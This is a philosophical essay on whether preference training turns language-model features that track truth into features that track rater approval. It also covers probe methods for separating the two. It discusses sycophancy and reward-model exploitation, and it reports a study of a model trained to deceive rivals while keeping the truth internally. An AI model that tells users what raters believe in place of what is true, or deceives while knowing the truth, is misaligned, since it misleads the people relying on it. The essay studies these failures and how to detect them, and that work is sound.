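Even when the penalty does restore a feature, it does so for the sake of resemblance to the starting model. Suppose the only possible answers about Pennsylvania's capital are "Harrisburg" and "Philadelphia", both have the same reward, and the starting model gives the true one 70% of the time. If training drifts to 50%, the distance is

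0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.7) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.3) = 0.087

If the starting model gives the false answer 70% of the time, the same drift to 50% also produces a distance of 0.087. The penalty therefore discourages drift away from a popular error as much as drift away from a true answer. It also applies only to answers, so a feature could change completely without being penalized if the answers stayed the same.

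On a strict recent-history view, a feature that survives only because of the penalty therefore has the function of helping to reproduce the starting model's answers. Someone could reply that where those answers were true, the feature helps reproduce them by tracking truth, so the penalty maintains truth-tracking as a means of reproducing them. That reply has some force for a feature that was usually right. But the same argument applies equally to a feature that tracked popular belief in the starting model, so the penalty can only preserve whatever the feature was already doing.

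Preference training may also directly maintain a feature's function of tracking truth. Raters reject many errors that they recognise, and current assistants are usually also trained with rewards determined by automatic checks. If a truth feature helps a model avoid those errors or pass those checks, training has recently favoured it for tracking truth. The same feature might also help the model win approval for convincing falsehoods. These theories allow a part to have two functions, as feathers both keep a bird warm and help it fly. Preference training could therefore add a function without removing the old one.

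### Functions from designers and users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues against relying on training history to determine functions. AI systems are artefacts, so on this view their functions come from the people who design, deploy or use them. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict text. A component has a "deployment function" F if it contributes to the whole system's function by doing F.

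Hurshman objected in 2024 that engineers don't know what the components of an opaque network do, so their intentions can't give those components functions. The reply in the abstract is the example of ancient Roman concrete. It is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals had the function of forming plates because that was how the minerals served this purpose.

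The abstract's main argument is that researchers who study a network's internal activity usually want to predict and fix failures in its present use, so its training history seems less relevant to them than what people now need the model to do. This is a good reason to care about deployment functions, but a weaker reason to give up historical ones, which serve the different purpose of explaining why a feature is there.

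If preference training made a truth feature track acceptability, the deployment view would seem to count the change as a malfunction in a chatbot meant for factual questions. But popular beliefs are mostly true, so tracking acceptability would still help the chatbot answer many questions correctly, and the definition could therefore count this as the feature's function. To avoid this result, the definition would need to specify which contributions count.

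Deployment functions can also change without any training. One company might use a model to answer factual questions while another uses the same parameters in a sales assistant, and a feature could have a different function in each product. Shea allows intentional design as another source of functions and accepts that functions from different sources can conflict. Someone could use a glow worm as a switch that turns on the heating after dark, though glow worms did not evolve to do this. Similarly, a feature could have one function from its training and another from its users.

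### The right structure without a history

Historical theories face a well-known objection, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies to AI. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact physical duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" behaves just like the original, but no selection or learning shaped its internal states, so on a historical theory they represent nothing. Ramana, a participant in the online discussion *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, makes the same point about "swamp hearts". They pump, and Ramana thinks that denying them a function misses why we care about functions.

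Shea accepts that a newly formed swamp creature has no representations, but argues that it starts to acquire them once it learns from feedback or survives because of what it does. This makes it easier to accept that an animal could lack representations at first. A network that appeared by accident, with fixed parameters, would not learn in this way, so it might have no functions until someone trained it or put it to use.

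Theories of function that ignore history have difficulties too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a part's function is something it is disposed to do, a damaged part that loses the disposition also loses the function, so it cannot malfunction. Shea adds that almost any effect might be beneficial in some future circumstances, so forward-looking theories assign too many functions. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that every ahistorical version of teleosemantics faces a dilemma because it relies on dispositions.

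The objection matters in practice for research on truth features. Suppose two networks have identical parameters, but training rewarded one for correct answers and the other for approval. Every probe and intervention would give the same result in both. On a historical theory, their features could still have different functions, and researchers would need records of the training to tell them apart.

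### What follows for a feature with a new use

Suppose pretraining kept a feature because it separated true statements from false ones. Suppose preference training then leaves the feature's response unchanged, but later layers start using it to choose answers that raters will approve. The accounts disagree about the feature's function in this case.

| Account | What determines the function | The feature after preference training |
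|---|---|---|
| Selection at any time | Whatever selection has favoured it for | It keeps the function of tracking truth and may gain another |
| Recent selection | What recent selection favoured it for | It keeps the old function only if tracking truth helped it to survive this training |
| Continuing usefulness (Schwartz) | Past selection together with recent usefulness | It keeps the old function while tracking truth still improves the model's score |
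| Use of the state (Papineau) | The condition under which its use achieves its end | It comes to represent acceptability if approval is now the end |
| Deployment | What people use the whole system for | It depends on the product, and may differ between products |

Papineau's view is the most favourable to re-functioning here, but a story by Pietroski, recounted in the encyclopedia, suggests a difficulty for it. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps them safe. On Millikan's theory, the brain state therefore represents the absence of predators. Pietroski thinks it represents red, because the kimu would eagerly walk into a crowd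 of predators to reach a red flag.

Millikan accepts the surprising conclusion, and someone could also accept that a feature represents acceptability while it still responds to truth. But that would be hard to believe if the feature kept marking as true the claim that Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique, which most people in the pilot test got wrong. A change in how the feature is used is better evidence that it has a new function if its response to such unpopular truths has also changed.

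## Does preference training select for truth or for approval?

On most of these accounts, a feature's function depends on what training favoured it for. Preference training rewards answers that raters approve, but most of those answers are also true, so the training history is consistent with selection for approval or selection for truth. Philosophers of biology face the same problem whenever two properties occur together. If a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls are green, the sieve selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. We need to know whether preference training selects answers for being true or for being approved.

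### The argument for re-functioning

The argument has four premises:

1. Some features of a base model have the function of tracking truth.
2. If later training selects a feature for tracking something else, the new function replaces the old one.
3. In preference training, an answer's reward depends on whether raters accept it. Its truth matters only by affecting what they accept.
4. A truth feature that survives preference training does so because it helps the model identify answers that raters will accept, not because it identifies true ones.

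If all four are right, preference training gives truth features the function of tracking acceptability in place of truth.

Premise 1 is doubtful for base models that track only patterns in text. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) explains that whether it holds also depends on which text the models learned from. Teachers, record-keepers and people who take measurements correct their mistakes, and a model can benefit from those corrections if their effects survive in its training data. Propaganda can leave equally persistent patterns in a model, but its writers mostly adjusted it to audience reactions or a party's wishes. A base model trained on enough propaganda might therefore have features that track persuasiveness before any rater sees its answers.

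Premise 2 depends on recent selection taking priority. Someone who counts selection at any time would conclude only that the feature has gained a second function. Preference training is also short compared with pretraining, so it is unclear how much it can do. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) thinks it would be odd if such a marginal procedure decided whether a model's states are about the world, because it isn't what makes language models so impressive. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and meaning are separate. Many simple animals have meaningful internal states, and a procedure that hardly improves a model's performance can still introduce a new standard for what counts as correct.

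If that reply works for truth, it works equally well for approval. But premise 2 requires the new standard to replace the old one, not just to be added to it.

### From a true answer to a changed model

Premise 3 describes a causal chain. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Poland and a model answers "Warsaw". A rater has learned from school, maps or the news that Warsaw is the capital, so the rater believes the answer and therefore approves it. The reward model, which learned from many such approvals, gives the answer a high score. Training then changes the network's weights to make similar answers more likely. The fact that Warsaw is the capital is one cause of that change.

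In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams sees an important difference between pretraining and preference training. Pretraining doesn't penalize a likely continuation for being false. But in preference training, developers may ask raters to look for honest and helpful answers, and these raters reject false answers because they are false. Williams concludes that a model trained this way can have the task of giving answers that track the truth.

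Williams imagined Poland quietly moving its capital to Kraków. "Warsaw" could then be the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital but still a successful prediction of the next word. The example also challenges the idea that preference training selects for truth, because raters who hadn't heard about the move could approve "Warsaw".

| Who judges the answer | Answer approved before the move | Answer approved after the move |
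|---|---|---|
| A rater who hasn't heard about the move | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| A rater who has read about the move | Warsaw | Kraków |
| A rater who looks it up in an old atlas | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| A rater who looks it up in an updated reference work | Warsaw | Kraków |

Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków before the training, and the model learned this from a few news reports, so it answers "Kraków" 60% of the time and "Warsaw" otherwise. If raters choose "Warsaw" in 90% of comparisons, training with a β of 1 multiplies the odds of "Warsaw" by 9. The model then gives the true answer only 14% of the time, because the raters didn't believe it.

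The result is less clear if Poland moves its capital after training ends. Raters approved "Warsaw" when it was both true and widely believed, so training could have selected for either property. Williams can then say that the model's task is to name the capital and that it has started to fail at it.

If the facts change but raters haven't heard the news, the reward stays the same. It would change if their beliefs did, which supports premise 3. Truth still has some influence, because raters are trying to reward true answers. They originally believed "Warsaw" because it was the capital, and they will approve "Kraków" once they hear the news. But the training receives only their approval, which has the same effect whether or not they are right.

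### The case that raters select for truth

The 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that human feedback measures a model against the world, because it can include a requirement to be truthful. Internal states that help the model meet this requirement acquire the function of carrying information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière then thought it more speculative that pretraining alone could do this. Their main example of how it might was a model trained on records of games, where the best way to predict the next move may be to work out the rules.

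A 2025 version gives separate arguments for pretraining and preference training, and illustrates the second with an imaginary case in which judges compare pairs of answers solely by which one contains more truthful information and fewer falsehoods. Developers then apply DPO to the judges' choices. This training favours internal states that help the model be accurate, so those states have the function of carrying information about the facts. A footnote limits the conclusion to subjects on which the training emphasised accuracy.

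We can't use this imaginary case to determine whether training selects for truth or for approval, because its judges never make mistakes. People who try to reward only truth still have to rely on what seems true to them. If they are always right, rewarding what they believe produces the same model as rewarding what is true. Grindrod describes the procedure more cautiously, as making a model more likely to produce outputs "labelled as true". In the Kraków case, uninformed raters would give that label to "Warsaw".

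*Are language models rational?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion to Coelho Mollo and Millière by asking when an internal state counts as a belief. A base model's states may represent the world even though truth is not part of what makes them correct, because pretraining rewards only text prediction. Human feedback can reward truthfulness, and states can become beliefs if training selects them for contributing to truthfulness. If so, preference training gives a model truth-tracking functions it may not have had before, which is the opposite of re-functioning.

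These arguments can allow for random mistakes by raters, because a model can't predict them and giving the true answer remains its best way to win approval. But many raters may make the same mistake, such as assuming that a country's largest city is its capital, and the model may be able to predict it from the question. A model that learns to predict such mistakes can win more approval than one that always gives the true answer. Re-functioning therefore requires raters whose errors are predictable.

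### The case that raters select for belief

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the same kind of theory to reach a different conclusion. It argues that features in base models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of answers. This supports the idea that preference training ties features to belief, but it conflicts with premise 1, because features that had only represented word statistics would have had no truth-tracking function to lose.

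Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training selects among a model's internal states, but asks by what standard. A rater compares an answer with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a number that makes similar answers more or less likely. The raters have dealt with the world themselves, whereas the model only has to produce text that satisfies them. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters.

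Cojocariu illustrates this with people who settle on Mars and bring a model trained on Earth. The settlers' language soon changes, because going outside without protection would now kill them. The model may still suggest stepping outside for some fresh air, and will keep doing so until its training data includes text by the settlers. The example shows that a model's knowledge can be out of date, but it also suggests that raters can pass on facts about their surroundings, because settlers who rated the model's answers would immediately reject that advice.

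*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) notes that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide their training data and feedback, and that those people can easily distort these truths. But relying on other people doesn't by itself mean that a model's internal states are about those people's beliefs. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, most of us have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, yet our thoughts are still about uranium.

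The more important difference is that someone whose informants were wrong about uranium may later discover the mistake through an experiment or a better source. In preference training, by contrast, an answer that matches an error shared by all the raters earns a high reward every time.

Reynolds adds that approval is also a fact about the world. A group of raters may like deference or a confident tone, and RLHF can make a model respond very accurately to that preference. On this view, a sycophantic model accurately tracks the wrong target. The dispute is therefore more about which facts training made the model respond to than about whether it responds to facts at all.

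The positions disagree about the base model as well as about the effect of preference training.

| Position | What the base model tracks | What it tracks after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| *The Vector Grounding Problem* | Facts, in some domains | Facts, where the feedback rewards accuracy |
| Williams | Word statistics, possibly with the help of facts | Facts, where raters reject false answers |
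| *Are language models rational?* | Possibly the world, but without truth as a standard | Truth, where the feedback rewards it |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Word statistics | Human beliefs |
| Cojocariu | Patterns in text | Patterns in text that satisfy raters |
| Re-functioning | Truth | What raters will accept |

Re-functioning requires parts of two opposing positions, namely something like Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that pretraining can produce features that track facts, and Cojocariu's view that raters select for what satisfies them. Someone who denies either part can still think preference training makes models less truthful, but would have to describe the change differently.

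Another description of the change may be better than "truth" or "acceptability". Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that models directly represent a class of appropriate texts, which the models' makers construct, rather than the world. In a 2026 blog post about their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or fully "alien". A feature might track something that matters for prediction or reward but doesn't match any human concept. For example, it might respond to what a cautious encyclopedia would state, which is usually true and usually acceptable but isn't the same as either.

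### What feeds the frog

Williams and Cojocariu both compare language models to the frog that snaps at flies, but they draw different lessons. For Williams, frogs kept snapping at small dark things because these were usually nutritious, so a frog fails when it catches something inedible. Similarly, a model that kept a habit because it led to true answers fails when it gives a false one. Cojocariu emphasises that a frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry, whereas a model is selected for the quality of its text.

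If a frog snaps at 100 dark specks, of which 90 are flies and 10 are pellets, it gets 90 meals. But if a model gives 100 answers that raters believe, of which 90 are true and 10 are false, it gets 100 rewards, because raters approve the false answers as readily as the true ones.

If the frog learned to tell flies from pellets, it would avoid ten useless snaps without losing any food, so natural selection would favour that ability. But if the model learned to recognise the ten falsehoods and replaced them with truths that the raters disbelieve, it would lose ten rewards. Preference training would therefore favour a model that kept giving the false answers.

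If the frog's visual state represents food because food benefits the frog, the corresponding property in preference training is acceptability to raters. A falsehood that raters believe is like a fly, because they reward it as much as a truth they believe. A truth that no rater believes goes unrewarded, so it is like a pellet. This part of the comparison favours Cojocariu's side, at least for errors that the raters never discover.

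Neander thinks the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, whether or not it is edible. If she is right, the comparison with the frog gives less support to the idea that preference training gives truth features a new function. On her view, a feature's content depends more on what it responds to than on what is rewarded, so a feature that still responded to truth after preference training could still represent truth.

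### Why stop at the rater?

The argument that preference training selects for approval rather than truth seems to apply to approval too. In RLHF, an answer is rewarded when the reward model gives it a high score, whether or not any rater would approve it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models tended to favour answers with exaggerated traits, such as length and jargon, that people mildly disliked on average. So perhaps training selects for the score, and approval matters only by affecting the score.

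The argument for re-functioning has to explain why training selects for the raters' approval, rather than for the reward model's scores or for truth. One could say the scores are only a stand-in for approval, because the reward model learned from raters. But the raters learned from the world, so the same reasoning would make their approval a stand-in for truth.

"Raising the score" may be too general a description of a feature's function. Every feature that training favours helps to raise the score, just as every organ that natural selection favours helps an animal to survive or reproduce. We still say that the heart's function is to pump blood, because that is its particular contribution. Similarly, we have to say how a feature raises the score. A feature could do this by specialising in predicting the score, but the comparison with the heart gives no reason to favour approval over truth.

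A better reason is based on which errors someone can correct. Reynolds uses the term "corrective control" for a system's ability to detect and repair new mismatches with a target. Information about the target has to reach the system, and the system has to be able to detect a mismatch. Its check for mismatches mustn't simply repeat the original error, and it has to be specific enough to guide a response. The response then has to improve the result in time.

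Developers can correct mismatches between reward model scores and human approval by showing people new answers, finding high-scoring ones that people dislike, and training a new reward model on the new judgements. Over several rounds, a feature that exploits a weakness of one reward model will lose its advantage, while a feature that helps win people's approval will remain useful. But if the raters share a false belief, new ratings will repeat the error.

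DPO avoids part of the problem, because no learned score stands between the raters' choices and the changes to the model.

This suggests that, to identify what training selects for, we should trace the chain back from the score towards the truth as far as someone can still detect and repair mismatches. If developers train a model once against a fixed reward model and never check the result, they select for its score. If they repeatedly collect judgements from people who rely on their own beliefs, they select for those people's approval. If the raters check answers against good sources, the training comes close to selecting for truth.

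The rule goes further than Reynolds, who uses corrective control to explain how systems get things right, not what their states represent. It also makes a feature's function depend on how thoroughly developers check their work, which may seem strange. Any theory that relies on training history has a similar result, because it lets two identical features have different functions if their histories differ. Under the rule, premise 3 is defensible if it is read as describing training with repeated feedback from people who can't or don't check the facts.

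### Knowing the truth in order to win approval

Premise 4, the weakest step in the argument, moves from the answers that training selects to the features that help produce them. A map publisher exists to make money, but its surveyors' job is to measure land accurately, because customers stop buying maps that get them lost. Similarly, a model selected for approval could contain a feature whose function is to tell true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein think that models may well represent truth because tracking it is useful in many contexts, and predicting what raters will approve could be one of them.

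How much truth helps a model predict raters' approval depends on how well the model can predict their beliefs directly. Suppose a model has to predict which of two answers the raters will approve, and it has two features to use. A truth feature always identifies the true answer, which the raters believe 90% of the time. A belief feature identifies the answer that people like the raters tend to believe, but it is sometimes wrong about what these raters believe.

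If the belief feature matches the raters 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to theirs, the chance that the raters side with the truth when the two features disagree is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

The model would therefore win more approval by following the truth feature. The table shows how this changes as the belief feature improves.

| How often the belief feature matches the raters | Chance that raters side with the truth when the features disagree | Better guide to approval |
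|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | Truth feature |
| 90% | 50% | Neither |
| 95% | 32% | Belief feature |

In this example, truth is the better guide to approval until the model can predict the raters' beliefs as reliably as the raters know the facts. A base model learns a lot about popular beliefs from human text, so it may reach that point for famous misconceptions. On less familiar questions, it may be better at identifying the facts than at predicting what raters believe. Training would then favour the truth feature because it tracks truth, even though the goal of training is approval.

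A model may also need a fact to answer one question after raters have taught it not to state that fact in answer to another. Suppose raters approve "Philadelphia" when a user asks for the capital of Pennsylvania. Another user wants to write to the state's governor, whose office is in Harrisburg, and this time a rater checks the address. A model can win approval in both cases if it retains the fact that Harrisburg is the capital and overrides it only when someone asks for the capital directly. Williams's imagined base model, which starts from the real capital to imitate someone bad at geography, works similarly.

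In this arrangement, the model would have a truth feature that still tracks truth and another mechanism that adjusts the answer to fit what raters believe. Preference training would have changed the readout but not the truth feature's function. It would also have favored keeping the truth feature accurate, since the adjustment works only if the model represents what it is adjusting.

But this protection doesn't apply when raters share a false belief and no other rewarded answer depends on the truth. Training then doesn't reward the model for continuing to mark the true statement as true. Changing the truth feature on such questions might even be simpler than keeping it accurate and adjusting the output later. We can't predict from the theory of selection which solution gradient descent will find.

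Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a general claim about truth features. A feature that helps a model with geography, medicine and arithmetic has probably raised the model's approval mostly by distinguishing true statements from false ones, and a few rewarded falsehoods wouldn't clearly give it a new function. The premise is more plausible for a feature that mainly affects subjects on which raters make predictable mistakes. A feature used for both kinds of subject could have the function of tracking truth and also help the model win approval for some falsehoods.

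### How the verdict depends on raters, sources and subjects

Preference training is more likely to select for truth when the raters are experts, because experts recognise more errors. Reynolds proposes judging a checker by how often it repeats an error the model has already made and how often it interferes with a correct answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions wrongly. Lay raters who share its error on 60 of them can correct at most 40, while experts who share its error on only 10 can correct up to 90.

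Lay raters are especially unreliable on popular misconceptions. The base model may have learned these errors from text by people who share the raters' beliefs, so a rater's judgement provides little independent evidence. Experts can share errors too. If a group of doctors all learned a treatment that later research showed to be harmful, their approval would favour the outdated advice.

Experts also differ from lay raters in how much they could teach a model about the truth. Reynolds predicts that preference training will mostly improve how well a model fits into a conversation, and will improve accuracy mainly where raters have evidence that depends on the facts in question. This prediction is not an experimental result, but it fits the Kraków case. Raters who had followed the news would make "Kraków" more likely, while better-educated raters who hadn't heard about the move would not.

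Checking a source can make up for a rater's lack of expertise, but training then selects for agreement with the source. A rater who uses an updated reference work will approve "Kraków", and one who uses an old atlas will approve "Warsaw". Agreement with the source tracks truth only as far as its maintainers notice and correct errors. Checking also doesn't help when raters trust a confident belief over the source. Someone who looks up Pennsylvania's capital and dismisses the entry as a mistake would still reward "Philadelphia".

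Automatic checks, such as running tests on a program or verifying each step of a proof, can remove the need to rely on a rater's belief. Reynolds notes that such checks correct a model against a target that someone has specified independently of approval. But their coverage can be incomplete, and they stop correcting the model when training ends. A model that learned arithmetic from checked answers may calculate well, but that training gives it no means of checking a figure in today's news.

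Current assistants usually receive several of these kinds of training, and one feature may affect answers in all of them. Training on automatically checked mathematics could reinforce a feature for tracking truth, while training on ratings of history answers reinforces it for tracking what people believe. The mathematics could help keep the feature accurate in history if it works in much the same way across both subjects, but if the model has largely separate features for the two, the mathematics would do little to stop the history feature from shifting towards what people believe.

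Which rater errors matter therefore depends on the subject. On facts that nearly everyone knows, a model earns almost the same reward by aiming for truth as by aiming for approval, so training puts little pressure on a feature to shift from tracking truth to tracking approval. The pressure is clearer for popular misconceptions, because many raters reject the true answer and the model can predict that they will. On obscure questions, raters may have no prior belief and no time to check. Training would then favour whatever makes an answer convincing, such as plausible detail, and a feature could come to track plausibility even though the raters held no popular misconception.

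## What training could do to a truth feature, and how to tell

Suppose a base model has a feature that marks the statements about the femur and Mozambique as true and those about Philadelphia and Chicago as false, and later layers use it to answer questions. Preference training with raters who share popular errors could affect this feature in several ways, some of which a probe can't distinguish from each other.

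### Four possible outcomes

Training may leave the feature unchanged, so that it still tracks truth and guides the answers. It may bypass the feature, which still tracks truth while later layers base the answer on something else, such as a feature for what people generally believe. It may shift the feature to respond to acceptability, so that it marks the Philadelphia statement as true. Or it may repurpose the feature, which responds to every statement as before but now helps later layers predict what raters will approve.

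The table shows how the feature would mark a statement from each group and how the model would answer a question about Mozambique or Philadelphia.

| Outcome | Femur (true, believed) | Mozambique (true, disbelieved) | Philadelphia (false, believed) | Chicago (false, disbelieved) | Answers about Mozambique and Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | True | True | False | False | Correct |
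| Bypassed | True | True | False | False | Popular |
| Shifted | True | False | True | False | Popular |
| Repurposed | True | True | False | False | Either |

A repurposed feature allows either answer, because later layers may follow it on obscure questions and override it on popular errors.

A probe gives the same results whether a feature is unchanged, bypassed or repurposed. A perfect probe score can therefore rule out a shift but not re-functioning, because repurposing counts as re-functioning on a theory like Papineau's, which is based on how a state is used. It does not count as re-functioning on Neander's theory.

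A shift in the feature is not conclusive either. If training rewarded "Philadelphia" many times, the model may have learned a false fact. A feature that then marks the statement as true would reflect an ordinary factual error, as it would if the model had learned the error from an encyclopedia. To check whether the feature instead follows what people believe, researchers could test popular errors that never came up in preference training. If the feature has started to mark those as true too, it probably does follow what people believe.

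### How a belief feature can pass as a truth feature

Suppose raters are right about 95 of 100 test statements. A feature that tracks only the raters' beliefs would score 95% as a truth probe. It would score higher than a feature that does track truth, but imperfectly, and is right 90% of the time.

Now suppose the test set has 25 statements from each of the four groups. The belief feature is right about the 50 statements on which belief matches truth and wrong about the other 50, so its score falls to 50%. The imperfect truth feature still scores about 90%, provided its errors are unrelated to what raters believe. A feature that responds to nothing would score 50%, the same as the belief feature, so the results for each group matter more than the total. It would get about half of every group right, whereas the belief feature gets every conflict statement wrong (the true statements that raters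 disbelieve and the false ones they believe) and everything in the other two groups right.

The data used to train a probe can fail to distinguish the truth from the answer a model is supposed to give. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to report the number truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the required answer is always the true number, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets the same labels whether researchers want it to detect the truth or the required answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

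With rivals, the true number and the required answer are always opposites. Jayabahu scores a probe by the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe that scores *a* as a detector of truth with rivals must score 1 − *a* as a detector of the required answer. In a model that had learned through reinforcement to deceive rivals, probes trained only on allies scored an average of 0.006 for truth, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. Someone who saw only the first number might conclude that the model no longer held the truth. But probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth. (The prompt states the number, so these probes may be reading a stored copy of it.)

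The same holds for a probe trained on statements like those about the femur and Chicago. On conflict statements, its scores for truth and belief must add up to 1.

Averages over all four groups can separate the two properties. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, devised the calculation to distinguish whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct, but it works just as well here. Let A, B, C and D be the average internal activity for statements like those about the femur, Mozambique, Philadelphia and Chicago respectively. Then

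truth direction = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

belief direction = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

The first formula compares true statements with false ones while holding belief fixed, and the second compares believed statements with disbelieved ones while holding truth fixed. Added together, they give A − D, which is the direction researchers get if they use only statements like those about the femur and Chicago. That direction is a mixture, and it ranks the average Philadelphia-type statement above the average Mozambique-type statement by

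(length of belief direction)² − (length of truth direction)²

If the belief direction has length 3 and the truth direction has length 2, their squared lengths differ by 9 − 4 = 5, and the supposed truth probe follows belief wherever belief and truth conflict. It would still rank the femur statement above the Chicago statement, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

Lu's own experiments show that a third property, whether the model endorses an answer, can interfere. The ordinary direction often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. A feature might therefore mark the Philadelphia statement as true only because the model is mistaken. To reduce this risk, researchers should choose conflict statements that the base model judges correctly, preferably when asked in several ways.

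Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, built a dataset that could serve as a template for such a test set. For each of 15 historical characters, including Darwin, it contains false claims that the character would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light waves, and false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. It also contains true claims of both kinds, with 120 statements per character in each of the four groups. A language model wrote the statements, so the division between believed and rejected claims depends on how accurately the model described what people of the period thought.

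Researchers can find out what would have earned approval by having raters judge the statements under the same time limits and with the same access to sources as in training. Raters can also judge a statement together with an explanation, to cover claims they had no opinion about but find convincing once explained.

### Criteria for representation and belief

Even a feature that separates true from false in all four groups might not affect the model's answers. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns the three conditions for representation (information, use and misrepresentation) into tests.

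A pattern of activity carries information about a property if a probe trained on the pattern can predict the property on new inputs. If half of all statements are true, learning whether one is true gives 1 bit of information. A belief feature that is wrong about 5% of the true statements and 5% of the false ones supplies about 0.71 bits. The same feature supplies none on a test set split equally among the four groups (true and believed, true and not believed, false and believed, false and not believed). Whether a feature carries information about truth can therefore depend on the test set.

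To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers remove that information, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. In an example Harding discusses, a model continues "the man with the children" with 99% probability on "is" and 1% on "are". Without information about whether the subject is singular or plural, it should give each about 50%. If it switched to "was" instead, the intervention must have damaged something else.

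Misrepresentation requires that a model's internal activity can be wrong. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because its internal activity marks "waltzes" as a verb. If researchers correct the activity to mark the word as a noun, and the model then accepts the sentence, the original activity had misrepresented the word.

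*Use and usability* (2026) points out that people wearing goggles that shift the view may reach to the wrong side of an object, even though their internal states carry as much information about the scene as other people's. Likewise, a feature that marked every true statement as false and every false one as true would still carry complete information about truth.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues, against Harding, that a test for representation doesn't need a condition about misrepresentation, and that tying representation to a particular task makes the results less general. The second point matters for distinguishing truth from acceptability. Suppose a model says that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and researchers change the feature's value for that claim from true to false, after which the model says "Harrisburg". If success means correctness, the answer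 has improved, so the feature had misrepresented the truth. But raters who believe the capital is Philadelphia would approve of the new answer less, so if success means their approval, the feature had represented acceptability correctly. Harding lets researchers stipulate the task and the measure of success, but here people disagree about which measure is right.

Truth and belief usually coincide, so it is difficult to change one without disturbing the other. Harding suggests using inputs on which they differ, which here means conflict statements. If no intervention can separate the two even on those inputs, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the activity represents.

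Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more, because they want to know when a feature is enough like a belief to deserve the name. Their four criteria are matters of degree:

- Accuracy: the feature is mostly right about statements that the model should know.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together, so that it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
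- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when it decides what to output.

Accuracy alone has misled researchers before. Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that was right about more than 80% of common facts. When they added negated statements, its accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%, even though they had given it some negated examples in training.

They also warn that a feature for "believed by most Westerners" could pass a test of coherence. It wouldn't pass perfectly, so an additional test is to check whether the feature ever marks two claims as true but their combination as false. An accurate truth feature would never do this. A feature for majority belief could, because if 60% of people believe one claim and 60% believe another, as few as 20% may believe both. The test has little power for very popular errors, because if 90% of people believe each of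 two claims, at least 80% believe both.

A bypassed feature fails the use criterion, at least for the answers produced without it. A shifted feature fails accuracy only if the test set has enough conflict statements. If it has shifted for statements about history but not arithmetic, it also fails uniformity, and the pattern of failure would show which subjects the training affected. A repurposed feature can meet all four criteria. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, accurate beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, so using a feature to win approval doesn't disqualify it as a belief about what is true. Someone who prefers Papineau's theory would have to reject that conclusion or add a criterion about what the feature is used for.

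### Strengthening one of two rival correspondences

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on internal activity that mirrors which city is each country's capital, or which city's name appears most often with the country's name. For Nigeria, the capital is Abuja, but the name that appears most often is probably Lagos. Researchers would adjust the activity to fit the real capitals more closely, then separately adjust it to fit the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves performance more. Weakening the correspondence that the model relies on should also harm performance more than weakening the other.

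Williams would score a base model by how probable its text is and a preference-trained one by whether its answers are true. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 by moving two models' internal estimates of where cities are. Moving the estimates away from the real locations made the models clearly worse at naming each city's country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. But they tested no rival correspondence, and they scored the models by whether their answers were correct, even though the models had only learned to predict text.

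To adapt the experiment, researchers could push a feature towards truth on conflict statements, raising it for Mozambique and lowering it for Philadelphia, and then push it towards belief. Measuring the effect with direct questions would be circular, because if the answers follow the feature, a push towards truth makes them more correct and a push towards belief makes them more popular, whatever the feature's function. The result would then depend on whether the researchers chose correctness or approval as the measure of success.

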